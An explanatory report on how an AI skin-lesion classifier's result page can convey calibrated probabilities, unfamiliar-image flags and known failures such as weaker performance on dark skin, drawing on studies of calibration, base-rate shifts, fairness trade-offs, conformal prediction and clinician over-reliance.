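# How an AI diagnostic tool should tell users about its confidence, unfamiliar inputs and known failures: the case of a skin-lesion classifier

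## A skin-lesion classifier and the people who read its output

A skin-lesion classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a mole or other mark on the skin and returns a diagnosis, such as melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers. Developers train it on thousands of photographs with known diagnoses. According to *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (2026), the hard part is telling the few malignant (cancerous) lesions from the many benign (harmless) moles that look like them. Health services have begun to use these programs to sort patients, so that people who are likely to have cancer see a dermatologist sooner.

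Users cannot judge how reliable a diagnosis is from the label alone. The program may give the same label with a very high probability or a low one. The photograph may show a kind of lesion that was not in the training images, or the patient may belong to a group for whom the program makes more errors. Designers have to decide how to show all this on the result page.

The example throughout this report is an invented classifier used in a primary care clinic. Like many real models, it makes more errors on dark skin than on light skin. Its result never settles a diagnosis, because a dermatologist must first assess the lesion, a step referred to here as the *specialist review*. Real services might use the tool elsewhere. Jones, Calanzani and colleagues (2025), in *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, interviewed 29 patients, members of the public, clinicians and AI researchers.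 They found no consensus on where such a tool belongs, though most interviewees pictured patients or primary care staff using it.

### From photograph to diagnosis

A man of 58 shows his primary care physician a dark spot on his forearm. A nurse photographs it through a dermoscopic lens, a smartphone attachment that magnifies the skin, and uploads the picture. The classifier computes a *predicted probability* between 0 and 1 for each diagnosis on its list, and for melanoma it is 0.2. The physician can read this as a 20% chance of melanoma only if the classifier has good *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and outcomes. When a well-calibrated classifier gives lesions a 0.2 probability of melanoma, about 20% of them are melanomas.

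Next the program compares the number with a threshold. In the example, the developers set it at 0.1, so 0.2 gives a positive result and 0.05 a negative one. The right threshold depends on which errors matter more. All the groups that Jones and colleagues interviewed raised the difficulty of turning a continuous score into a yes-or-no referral decision, and several people suggested a middle band of lesions for further assessment. A threshold also hides information. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, describe a lesion with a 95% chance of being a harmless mole and a 5% chance of being a melanoma. A tool tuned to miss few cancers may label that lesion "melanoma".

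The physician reads the result page first and decides whether the man needs an urgent appointment or his photographs can wait for a dermatologist's routine assessment. The dermatologist sees the photographs and the result together, and decides whether the lesion looks like cancer and whether to take a biopsy, a tissue sample to examine under a microscope. The patient, who may also read the page, has to decide whether to keep the appointment and when to come back if the spot changes. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says that patients in England with a "benign" result from the AI tool now in use receive it with advice to keep monitoring the lesion and to seek help if it continues to change.

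Specialist review guards against the tool's misses. At the hospital in north-west England that Earnshaw and colleagues studied, dermatologists remotely checked 311 of the tool's diagnoses before patients came to the clinic or went home. Four lesions that the tool had classified as benign turned out to be cancers, none of them a melanoma.

### Counting right and wrong results

The chance that a lesion flagged by the tool is malignant depends on the *base rate*, the share of malignant lesions among those the clinic runs through the tool. NICE, which advises the UK health service on tests and treatments, reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) that only 6% of urgent UK referrals for suspected skin cancer prove to be cancer. The table applies that base rate to 1,000 invented lesions.

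| Result | Malignant | Benign | All lesions | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 57 | 282 | 339 | 17% (positive predictive value) |
| Negative | 3 | 658 | 661 | 0.5% |
| All | 60 | 940 | 1,000 | 6% (base rate) |
| Share the tool gets right | 95% (sensitivity) | 70% (specificity) | 71.5% | |

*Sensitivity* is the share of malignant lesions that the tool calls positive, and *specificity* is the share of benign lesions that it calls negative. *Positive predictive value* is the share of positive results that turn out to be malignant. A physician looking at a positive result needs the positive predictive value, which is far lower than a sensitivity of 95% might suggest. It also changes with the base rate. If only 20 of the 1,000 lesions were malignant, the same tool would find 19 of them but also call 294 benign lesions positive, and the positive predictive value would drop to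 6%.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. A program that called every lesion benign would be right 940 times in 1,000, compared with 715 for the tool in the table, but would miss every cancer. Published figures can also mislead. Earnshaw and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 46.5%, but they calculated it from 353 lesions with biopsy results. Dermatologists biopsy the lesions that worry them, so cancer is much more common in that group than among all referrals.

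### Four messages on one page

A result page can give users four separate pieces of information: how likely the diagnosis is, whether the tool can judge the image, how well the tool performs on similar patients, and what to do next. Interfaces often fail to distinguish them. For example, "Confidence: 97%" could be the probability of the diagnosis, a check on whether the tool can judge the image, or a score from last year's tests.

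The research literature supports keeping a model's confidence separate from its performance, though it doesn't always do so. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 papers on interfaces for health professionals and lists the model's prediction, its confidence, its performance, and background on its task and data as distinct items. Yet one of its examples of a confidence display comes from a system whose users wanted to know "how well the system can do", which sounds more like a question about performance.

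The predicted probability estimates how likely the diagnosis is, but that estimate can itself be uncertain. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) shows this with two heart patients. Kompa and colleagues trained 1,000 models on resampled versions of one dataset and compared their risk estimates for each patient. The averages were similar, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. They would flag the patient with the wider spread as needing more information before anyone made a clinical decision.

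A common cause of unreliable predictions is an *out-of-distribution input*, or unfamiliar image, which is unlike those on which the developers trained and tested the model. The page can show an *uncertainty flag*, a message that the prediction for this image may be unreliable. Another option is *abstention*, in which the tool withholds its prediction and the page tells the user so. (Kompa and colleagues use the word more loosely, to include cases where the prediction stays on display.) The need for abstention is not rare, since NICE cites data from health service sites in which about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway fell outside what the tool may assess. By contrast, a radiologist in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

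A classifier can give a diagnosis a high probability even when a separate measure indicates that the prediction is unreliable. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed lay people a case with a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 and a reliability score of 11, which measures how closely the image matches the training data. *MelanomaNet* (2025) includes a melanoma that the model classified with 100% confidence while a separate module marked it "UNCERTAIN". That flag came almost entirely from ambiguity in the image itself, which more training data would not remove. A flag that doesn't state its cause leaves the user unsure whether to take a new photograph, which may fix blur but won't help if the lesion is of a type that is rare in the training data.

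Developers learn how well the tool performs on patients like this one by testing it on groups of such patients. A *known failure mode* is a kind of case in which testing has shown that the tool errs more often. It belongs in the *limitations statement*, where developers state for whom, on what and how well they have tested the tool, and where nobody should use it. For skin tone, most such statements would use *skin phototype*, the Fitzpatrick scale from I (always burns) to VI (never burns), which is a weak stand-in. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* notes that Fitzpatrick designed the scale for white patients; types V and VI came later. In a study of 64 people, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the scale with readings from a colour-measuring device and found that each type spans a wide range of actual skin colours (*Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic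 dataset labeling*).

The score alone doesn't determine what to do next. AI researchers told Jones and colleagues that the decision to refer or biopsy depends on many factors besides the lesion's appearance, and that the model can't take those factors into account. In the running example, the next step always includes specialist review, and the score affects only how soon it happens.

### A misread result

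Suppose a woman with dark brown skin (phototype V) shows her physician a dark patch on the sole of her foot. The classifier's page reads "Melanoma: 3%. Low risk." The developers had few photographs of soles or of dark skin. The limitations statement, two clicks from that page, records both gaps.

The physician takes the 3% as proof that the tool could judge the image and "low risk" as advice to do nothing, so the photographs never go to a dermatologist. Eight months later the patch has grown, and a biopsy shows melanoma. The page accurately reported the model's output, but the 3% was only an estimate of likelihood, and a poor one. The physician used it to decide whether the image was suitable and what to do next.

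The details are realistic. NICE notes that lesions on the palms and soles are more common among people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, and that these lesions usually go straight to a dermatologist because they are unsuitable for AI assessment. It also recommends that a health professional review the case when the patient has black or brown skin, and it kept this recommendation in March 2026.

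Abstention can also mislead if the page doesn't say what to do next. A patient who reads only "No result" may think it means "nothing found". *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision tools, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for a closely related habit of treating a low score or the absence of an alert as active reassurance.

### What the two errors cost

Missing a melanoma delays treatment, sometimes fatally. *Statistics at a Glance*, from the US National Cancer Institute's SEER programme, puts five-year relative survival in the United States (survival compared with that of similar people without the disease) at 100% while the melanoma is confined to its original site, 76% once it has reached nearby lymph nodes and 34% once it has spread to distant parts of the body. Delay doesn't explain the whole gap, because fast-growing tumours are also more likely to have spread by the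 time anyone finds them. But a false "low risk" result gives a tumour months in which to spread.

An unneeded urgent referral worries the patient and may lead to a biopsy that leaves a scar. NICE describes a backlog of 441,000 dermatology appointments and a shortage of consultants, so urgent referrals for harmless spots also delay care for people with painful inflammatory disease. In the table above, the tool sends about five benign lesions to the urgent clinic for every cancer it finds. A lower threshold might catch one of the three missed cancers, but it would add many more unneeded referrals. Most people would accept some extra referrals to catch another cancer, but the right number depends on how many appointments the clinic has.

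### Trust and appropriate reliance

A result page should be judged by how users act on the tool's advice rather than by whether they trust the tool more, because their actions affect patients. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with advice. A person may rely on a system without trusting it much. *Appropriate reliance* means following the tool when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. A page that raised trust in all of the tool's advice would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. Ventura and colleagues accordingly argue that trust should match what the system can do.

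Too much trust can lead to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found a similar pattern beyond mammography, with incorrect advice lowering clinicians' performance in 9 of 10 studies.

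A single success rate can hide how people respond to correct and incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the advice was correct in 75% of trials. Participants in one condition followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. In another condition, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. These rates imply that participants in the second condition made more correct decisions overall, about 67% against 62%, because the advice was usually good, but they caught fewer of its errors. In a skin clinic, some of those errors would be missed melanomas, so a study of result pages should report how often users follow correct advice and how often they override wrong advice.

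### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use probability theory to work out what any tool's score means at a given base rate, but they have to test a particular model to find out whether its scores are reliable. They run the model on stored images with known diagnoses and measure how often it errs, for which patients, and whether it flags the cases it gets wrong. Nobody makes decisions based on the model's output during such a test, so the test doesn't show what users would do with that output.

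Surveys and interviews record what clinicians and patients want to see, which may differ from what helps them. In a *reader study*, people judge the same stored cases with and without the tool, which comes closer to measuring how they behave. Such a study can show that one display changes decisions more than another, but the mix of cases is often artificial. In the mammography experiment, the advice was wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than a clinic would tolerate. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, whose reactions are better evidence about patients than about dermatologists.

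The labels of authorised devices show what manufacturers disclose, but not whether anyone reads it. Studies of routine use follow real patients, but they can usually confirm a diagnosis only for lesions that clinicians chose to biopsy.

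## What a displayed probability means

The physician can rely on the 0.2 for the man's forearm spot only if the classifier is well calibrated, which developers have to check against real diagnoses in patients like those at this clinic. Most skin-lesion classifiers are neural networks, and their raw probabilities are often poorly calibrated.

### Defining and measuring calibration

Let s(x) be the melanoma probability that the classifier computes from photograph x, and let Y be 1 if the lesion is a melanoma and 0 if it isn't. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p,

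P(Y = 1 | s(X) = p) = p

A tool is perfectly calibrated if, among all lesions with a score of p, a share p are melanomas. A tool can meet this definition without telling lesions apart at all. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that assigns everyone the same number. In a clinic where 6% of lesions are malignant, a tool that printed "6%" for every lesion would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A good tool also needs *discrimination*, the ability to give malignant lesions higher scores than benign ones. Researchers usually measure it with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

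Many papers test only whether the top diagnosis is right as often as its probability implies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), for example, tests whether 80 of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. A classifier can pass this test and still give wrong melanoma percentages, because melanoma is often second or third on the list. At 20%, it may well be second for the forearm spot. A developer who wants to display a melanoma percentage therefore has to test that percentage directly.

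The usual picture of calibration is the *reliability diagram*. Testers sort lesions into bins by predicted probability and plot, for each bin, the share that turned out malignant against the average prediction. A perfectly calibrated tool gives points on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean that the tool overstates the risk. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average gap between prediction and outcome, with each bin weighted by its share of the lesions:

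ECE = sum over bins of (lesions in bin ÷ all lesions) × |share malignant − average prediction|

Here is an invented test on 1,000 lesions.

| Predicted probability | Lesions | Average prediction | Malignant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 600 | 4% | 12 (2%) | 2 points |
| 10–30% | 250 | 20% | 35 (14%) | 6 points |
| 30–100% | 150 | 60% | 60 (40%) | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.60 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.15 × 20, or 5.7 percentage points. It is this low because the tool is nearly right about the many low-risk lesions, which outweigh the few that matter most. A lesion with a prediction of about 60% has only a 40% chance of being malignant. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. Here it is 20 points, which readers would not see if the developer published only the ECE.

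### Why a raw score is not a probability

The last layer of a neural network computes one number for each diagnosis, called a *logit*, which can be any size and either sign. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits z into the scores that look like probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) ÷ sum over all diagnoses j of exp(z(j))

The results always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. This is true for any set of logits, including random ones, so it is not evidence that the results match real frequencies.

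Training pushes the network towards accurate probabilities, but only up to a point. Developers adjust the network to reduce a penalty, the negative log-likelihood, which grows as the probability assigned to the correct diagnosis shrinks. With unlimited data, the penalty would be lowest when the network's probabilities equalled the true ones. With a finite training set, the network eventually classifies nearly all the training images correctly, and after that the penalty can fall further only if the probabilities assigned to the correct diagnoses move closer to 1. Guo and colleagues saw this effect in a network trained on small photographs of everyday objects. Late in training, its error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27%, but the penalty on those images rose because its probabilities had become less accurate.

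The standard fix is *temperature scaling*. Developers divide every logit by one number, the temperature T, before applying the softmax. They choose the T that minimises the same penalty on images kept out of training. Networks are usually overconfident, so the best T is typically above 1, according to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024). A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together.

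Suppose a lesion has logits of 3 for a harmless mole, 1 for seborrheic keratosis (a harmless wart-like growth) and 0 for melanoma. The softmax gives 84%, 11% and 4%. With T = 2, it gives 63%, 23% and 14%. Temperature scaling keeps the diagnoses in the same order, so it never changes the top diagnosis or the accuracy that developers calculate from it. It can still change who gets a referral. The tool in the running example calls a lesion positive when melanoma reaches 10%, so this lesion goes from negative to positive. Developers therefore need to set the threshold after they calibrate, or recheck it afterwards.

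Recalibration works well on images like those used to fit it. In tests by Guo and colleagues, it cut one network's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 16.5% to 1.3%. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) reports a drop from 5.18% to 0.91% for its skin-lesion model, but that result is for the model's confidence in its top diagnosis, not for its melanoma probabilities in particular.

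Guo and colleagues found that larger and more accurate networks tended to be worse calibrated, and many later papers repeated the warning. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families and found that several of the newest were both very accurate and well calibrated, even before temperature scaling. The design of the network seemed to matter more than its size or the amount of training data. The tests used everyday photographs, so they don't establish how well any skin-lesion model is calibrated, but they show that nobody can infer a model's calibration from its accuracy or age.

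### Correcting for a different base rate

A tool whose probabilities are well calibrated in one clinic can give badly wrong ones in another because cancer is rarer there. Developers often work with image collections that contain a far higher proportion of cancer than any clinic sees. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues, 2023) uses PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian set of 2,298 skin photographs, 47% of which show malignant lesions. NICE reports malignancy in 6% of urgent UK referrals.

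A probability that is correct where a model was calibrated can be wrong in a clinic where cancer is less common. For example, a model might be calibrated where 30% of lesions are malignant, and give a 60% chance of cancer to 7% of malignant lesions and 2% of benign ones. Among 10,000 lesions in that setting, 210 of the 3,000 malignant lesions and 140 of the 7,000 benign ones would get this score. The score would be correct, since 210 of those 350 lesions, or 60%, would be cancers. In a clinic where 5% of lesions are malignant, the same rates would give this score to 35 of 500 malignant lesions and 190 of 9,500 benign ones. Only 35 of those 225 lesions, or about 16%, would be cancers, but the tool would still display 60%.

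The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem and is easiest to write in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its opposite. The odds that a lesion is malignant, given its score, equal the odds before anyone looked at it times a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often malignant lesions get that score than benign ones. In the example the ratio is 7% ÷ 2%, or 3.5. It belongs to the model and the lesions, so it stays the same when only the base rate changes. Dividing out the old base rate and multiplying in the new one gives

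new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate ÷ odds at the old base rate)

A 60% score has odds of 1.5. The base rates of 5% and 30% have odds of 0.053 and 0.429. The new odds are 1.5 × 0.053 ÷ 0.429 = 0.184, which is a probability of 0.184 ÷ 1.184, again about 16%. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the equivalent formula for any number of diagnoses. The formula multiplies each diagnosis's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

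The correction assumes that malignant lesions look the same in both places and that benign lesions do too. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes cases that fit this assumption: a disease becomes more or less common without changing its appearance, or developers deliberately add extra examples of a rare disease to the training data. A move from a specialist clinic to primary care fits it less well. Patients reach a specialist because someone found their lesion suspicious, so the benign lesions there probably look more like melanoma than those a family doctor sees. The corrected probability would still be better than the uncorrected one, but the developers would have to check it against diagnoses from the new clinic.

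Temperature scaling doesn't solve this problem, because dividing all the logits by the same number can't shift probability from one diagnosis to another in the way a new base rate requires. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested this on 30 medical imaging tasks, none of them on skin. They trained models, calibrated them on one mix of cases and tested them on increasingly imbalanced mixes, up to ten cases of one class for each case of another. Calibration got steadily worse, with or without temperature scaling. It stayed good when they combined temperature scaling with a separate offset for each class and weighted the calibration data to match the expected base rates. This required an estimate of how common each disease was at the new site, but no labelled images from there. Among 53 papers that used the same data,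 Godau and colleagues found only one that mentioned recalibration.

*Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that ranks 419 skin conditions, using cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco, where infections were more common than in the model's training data. Recalibrating the scores on a fifth of the local cases raised the share of cases with the right diagnosis in the top three from 73% to 77% for clinicians' photographs and from 70% to 78% for patients' own. The paper reports whether the ranking improved, but not whether the scores would have been accurate if shown as percentages.

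Correcting the percentage also changes what the referral threshold means. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)* that a doctor who biopsies at a 5% risk treats one missed melanoma as equal in harm to 19 unneeded biopsies. Likewise, referring at 10% treats one missed cancer as equal in harm to nine unneeded referrals. If the tool moves from a setting where 30% of lesions are cancers to one where 5% are, and its scores aren't corrected, a score of 10% means a true risk of about 1.3%. At that threshold, the clinic accepts about 73 unneeded referrals for each cancer caught. If the developers correct the score and leave the threshold at 10%, the tool flags far fewer lesions and misses more cancers. Someone has to choose between these two policies, either of which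 might be defensible.

Flores and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no decision needs calibration only around the threshold. As long as lesions above the threshold really have a risk above it, and lesions below have a risk below it, errors elsewhere on the scale don't affect the decision. If a page prints only "refer" or "don't refer", good calibration near the 10% threshold is enough. Printing the percentage requires good calibration at every value a user might see, which gives designers a reason to hesitate before doing so.

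### Right on average, wrong for a group

If a test finds that 200 of the 1,000 lesions the tool scored at 20% are malignant, the score matches the overall malignancy rate. It could still be too low for lesions on some skin tones and too high for lesions on others.

| | Lesions scored 20% | Malignant | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 900 | 171 | 19% |
| Darker skin | 100 | 29 | 29% |
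| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

For patients with lighter skin, the printed 20% is one percentage point too high, which makes no practical difference. For patients with darker skin, it is nine points too low, which understates their risk by about a third. A reliability diagram for all patients together would show a point exactly on the diagonal, because the small overestimate for the many patients with lighter skin cancels the large underestimate for the few with darker skin.

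The problem would also be hard to detect in this invented example. With 29 cancers among 100 lesions, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 21% to 39%. A tester with 100 dark-skinned patients at this one score could barely rule out a true share of 20%, and few collections have nearly that many.

Developers who find such a gap can calibrate the tool separately for each group, or use multicalibration, which aims for calibration in many overlapping groups at once. Separate calibration requires enough diagnosed lesions in each group. It also requires accurate records of each patient's skin tone, and the usual scale for recording it is poor.

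### Why calibrated scores give unequal error rates

When the base rate of cancer differs between groups, a tool generally cannot give percentages that are right for every group and also miss the same share of cancers in each. The example below shows why, using a tool with only two scores, 30% and 2%. The scores are exactly right in both groups, and anything above 10% counts as positive.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
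|---|---|---|
| Lesions scored 30% | 250, of which 75 malignant | 50, of which 15 malignant |
| Lesions scored 2% | 750, of which 15 malignant | 950, of which 19 malignant |
| Base rate | 9% | 3.4% |
| Sensitivity | 75 of 90 (83%) | 15 of 34 (44%) |
| Benign lesions called positive | 175 of 910 (19%) | 35 of 966 (4%) |

Cancer is rarer in group B, so calibrated scores have to be lower there on average, and a larger share of that group's cancers receive low scores. The tool therefore misses 56% of cancers in group B and 17% in group A, even though the probabilities it displays are calibrated in both groups.

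Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a general version in 2016, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If scores are calibrated within each group, then malignant lesions can have the same average score in both groups, and benign lesions likewise, only when the base rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly. Alexandra Chouldechova derived a related result for yes-or-no predictions. The number of false positives equals the number of true positives times (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing by the number of benign lesions gives

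false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

If two groups have different base rates, a classifier cannot have the same positive predictive value, sensitivity and false positive rate for both.

The conflict matters for skin tone because, as Ricci Lara and colleagues note, skin cancer is less common in people with dark skin and tends to be diagnosed at a later stage. They see a strong argument for calibration. If the scores are calibrated in every group, a single threshold gives a missed cancer the same weight relative to a false alarm for every patient, and patients with a 15% risk get the same treatment whatever their skin colour. The argument against it is that dark-skinned patients with melanoma are then more likely than light-skinned ones to be told that their lesion is low risk.

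Developers could instead use a different threshold for each group. *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025) examines this for a different task, outlining patches of psoriasis, where a single threshold marks too little of the affected area on dark skin. In a diagnostic tool, two patients who were both shown 6% could then get different advice, and the page would have to explain why. In the running example, a lower threshold for darker skin seems worth that difficulty, because the dermatologist's review will catch most of the extra false alarms, while a missed melanoma may not be examined again.

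None of this excuses a tool that does badly on dark skin because its developers had few photographs of it. In the table, a better model would move some of the 19 missed cancers in group B from the 2% pile to a higher one. Sensitivity would rise, and the scores could stay calibrated. The mathematics rules out perfect equality, but most tools could improve a lot before reaching that limit.

### Lists of diagnoses with a guarantee

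A *conformal prediction set* replaces the single percentage with a list of possible diagnoses. The lists are built so that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, will contain the correct diagnosis. A list might have one diagnosis for an easy image and four for a difficult one. The method works with any classifier and doesn't require calibrated probabilities.

The developers start with images, say 999, that they didn't use in training and whose diagnoses they know. For each image, they compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct diagnosis, so a high value means that the classifier did badly. They sort the values from lowest to highest and take the 900th, because 90% of (999 + 1) is 900. If that value is 0.88, the list for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.88, or 12%. If the forearm spot has 61% for a harmless mole, 20%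 for melanoma, 14% for seborrheic keratosis and 5% for basal cell carcinoma (a common, slow-growing skin cancer), the list contains the first three.

The guarantee holds if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 999, because the value for the new image is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, and whenever it is, the correct diagnosis is on the list.

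That 90% is an average over all patients, so the lists can be much less reliable for some groups. Suppose the lists contain the right diagnosis for 828 of 900 patients with lighter skin and 72 of 100 with darker skin. The total is 900 of 1,000, which meets the guarantee, but coverage is 92% in one group and 72% in the other. Coverage can also differ between diagnoses. In a clinic where 60 of 1,000 lesions are malignant, lists that included the right diagnosis for 900 of the 940 benign lesions and for none of the cancers would still meet the guarantee. For a tool meant to find melanoma, an overall 90% is close to meaningless unless the developers also report coverage for melanoma.

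They can fix this by setting a separate cut-off for each diagnosis or each group, if they have enough images. *Beyond Confidence* (2023) used Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection whose 16,577 images include 573 of malignant melanoma, and set aside a quarter of the images for calibration. That quarter would include about 143 melanomas, or about 24 for each of the six skin phototypes if they were spread evenly.

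The guarantee also no longer holds when new patients differ from those used for calibration. Rikhye and colleagues' model produced a similar list of three to seven conditions without conformal prediction, using a cut-off tuned to 95% sensitivity on their development data. At the San Francisco clinics, the list contained the dermatologists' leading diagnosis in 85% of cases with clinicians' photographs and 83% with patients' photographs. These figures rose to 93% and 88% when the researchers resampled the cases to match the original mix of conditions, which suggests that the different mix caused much of the shortfall.

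### Calibration by skin tone

Few published studies have measured calibration by skin tone, and their results can't rule out a serious problem. Ricci Lara and colleagues trained a classifier on the Brazilian photographs, 1,494 of which came with a skin phototype, and compared lighter with darker skin over 25 splits of the data. The percentages looked less reliable for darker skin in the full collection, which had about 20 times as many light-skinned cases, but the difference disappeared when they cut the lighter-skin group to the size of the darker-skin group.

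The explanation is that small samples inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated tool gives ten lesions a score of 20%, the number of cancers will often be one or three instead of two, and the average gap from chance alone is about 10 percentage points. With 1,000 lesions it is about 1 point. ECE counts gaps in either direction as errors, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. Ricci Lara and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data in which they knew the true probabilities, and found that the effect is strongest for well-calibrated models, which developers are most likely to sell. Anyone comparing groups should use samples of equal size. But the finding doesn't prove that the classifier was equally well calibrated for both groups. A collection with so few dark-skinned patients could easily hide a nine-point gap like the one in the invented example.

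A larger audit has the same weakness. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) examined ADAE, which won an international melanoma-detection contest in 2020. They used a statistical test that searches for groups of patients whose risk the model gets wrong, without specifying the groups in advance. On the contest's 10,982 images, ADAE mostly overestimated risk, and age was the patient characteristic most closely tied to the errors. They also tested a second set of 603 lesions from a New York cancer centre, which did record phototype, and were somewhat surprised that it wasn't an important factor. But only 22 of those lesions were on type IV skin, three of them melanomas, and none were on brown or black skin (types V and VI), so the audit provides evidence only about pale and olive skin.

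Some developers overestimate risk on purpose. *Multimodal classification of skin lesions based on lightweight gated low-rank hyper-fusion network* reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 15% and defends it as a cautious choice, because training penalized missed cancers heavily and made the model more likely to flag lesions. Caution is sensible, but a lower threshold for flagging lesions would achieve it without distorting the percentages. Exaggerated percentages will frighten some patients, and physicians who notice that fewer than 40% of the lesions scored "40%" are cancerous may start to discount even the accurate scores.

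The 603 New York lesions come from the study by Marchetti and colleagues, in which dermatologists estimated the chance of melanoma before and after seeing ADAE's output. The output was a negative number rather than a percentage, and it was closer to zero for more suspicious lesions. After seeing it, the dermatologists became better at distinguishing melanomas from other lesions, with the AUC rising from 0.78 to 0.82. But their average estimate rose from 20% to 24%, when only 16% of the lesions were melanomas. Among the five dermatologists who contributed most of the cases, the average estimate moved closer to the truth for three and further away for two. The study had no comparison group that saw a calibrated percentage, so the unusual scale may not be the cause of that rise. Still, each dermatologist had to guess what probability the score corresponded to, and the developers could have done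 the conversion for them.

Clinicians also can't easily tell from their own impressions when a model's output is unreliable. In *Dermatologist versus artificial intelligence confidence in dermoscopy diagnosis* (2023), 29 dermatologists and a neural network diagnosed a series of lesions. Both did better on the lesions where they were more certain, but the network's uncertainty did not correlate with the dermatologists' confidence. The network's uncertainty is therefore worth displaying, because it gives dermatologists information they don't already have.

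### When a general-purpose model rates its own confidence

The general-purpose AI models behind chatbots can also name a skin condition from a photograph. When users ask how sure it is, such a model will reply with a rating or a percentage. The model generates this number as part of its text, and no one has fitted it to outcomes the way temperature scaling fits a classifier's probabilities.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on photographs that patients had taken themselves. Each model offered up to three diagnoses and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5. For 318 cases, the researchers checked how often at least one of three dermatologists had listed the same condition. Agreement was higher for diagnoses with higher ratings,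 but at the top rating of 5, at least one dermatologist had listed only 67% of Gemini's diagnoses and 47% of GPT-4o-mini's, with Claude in between.

These figures measure agreement, and no biopsy confirmed who was right. Dermatologists often disagree about photographs. In a subset of 78 fairly difficult cases, one dermatologist's first choice matched the leading diagnosis of the other two only 29% of the time. The photographs also included many rashes and infections, so the results don't apply directly to melanoma. The claim that the models are overconfident assumes that a rating of 5 out of 5 means 100%, which is a reasonable reading of the scale but not the only one.

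The models also gave their first diagnosis nearly the same rating in every case, averaging 4.1 to 4.2, and the ratings had almost no relation to how confident the dermatologists were (correlations of 0.05 to 0.18). This is a problem however one reads the scale, and recalibration can't fix it. A developer could relabel "5" as "67%", but almost every patient would still get the same percentage. Dolphin and Knowles conclude that a clinic shouldn't use these ratings to decide which cases a human should see.

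Further training can help, at least on some questions. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models on multiple-choice questions about many kinds of medical images. For one of them, MedGemma, stated confidence had an average ECE of 42%. After they trained it to match its confidence to how often it answered correctly, the average ECE fell to 16%. The training included questions with the image blacked out, where the model's confidence should drop.

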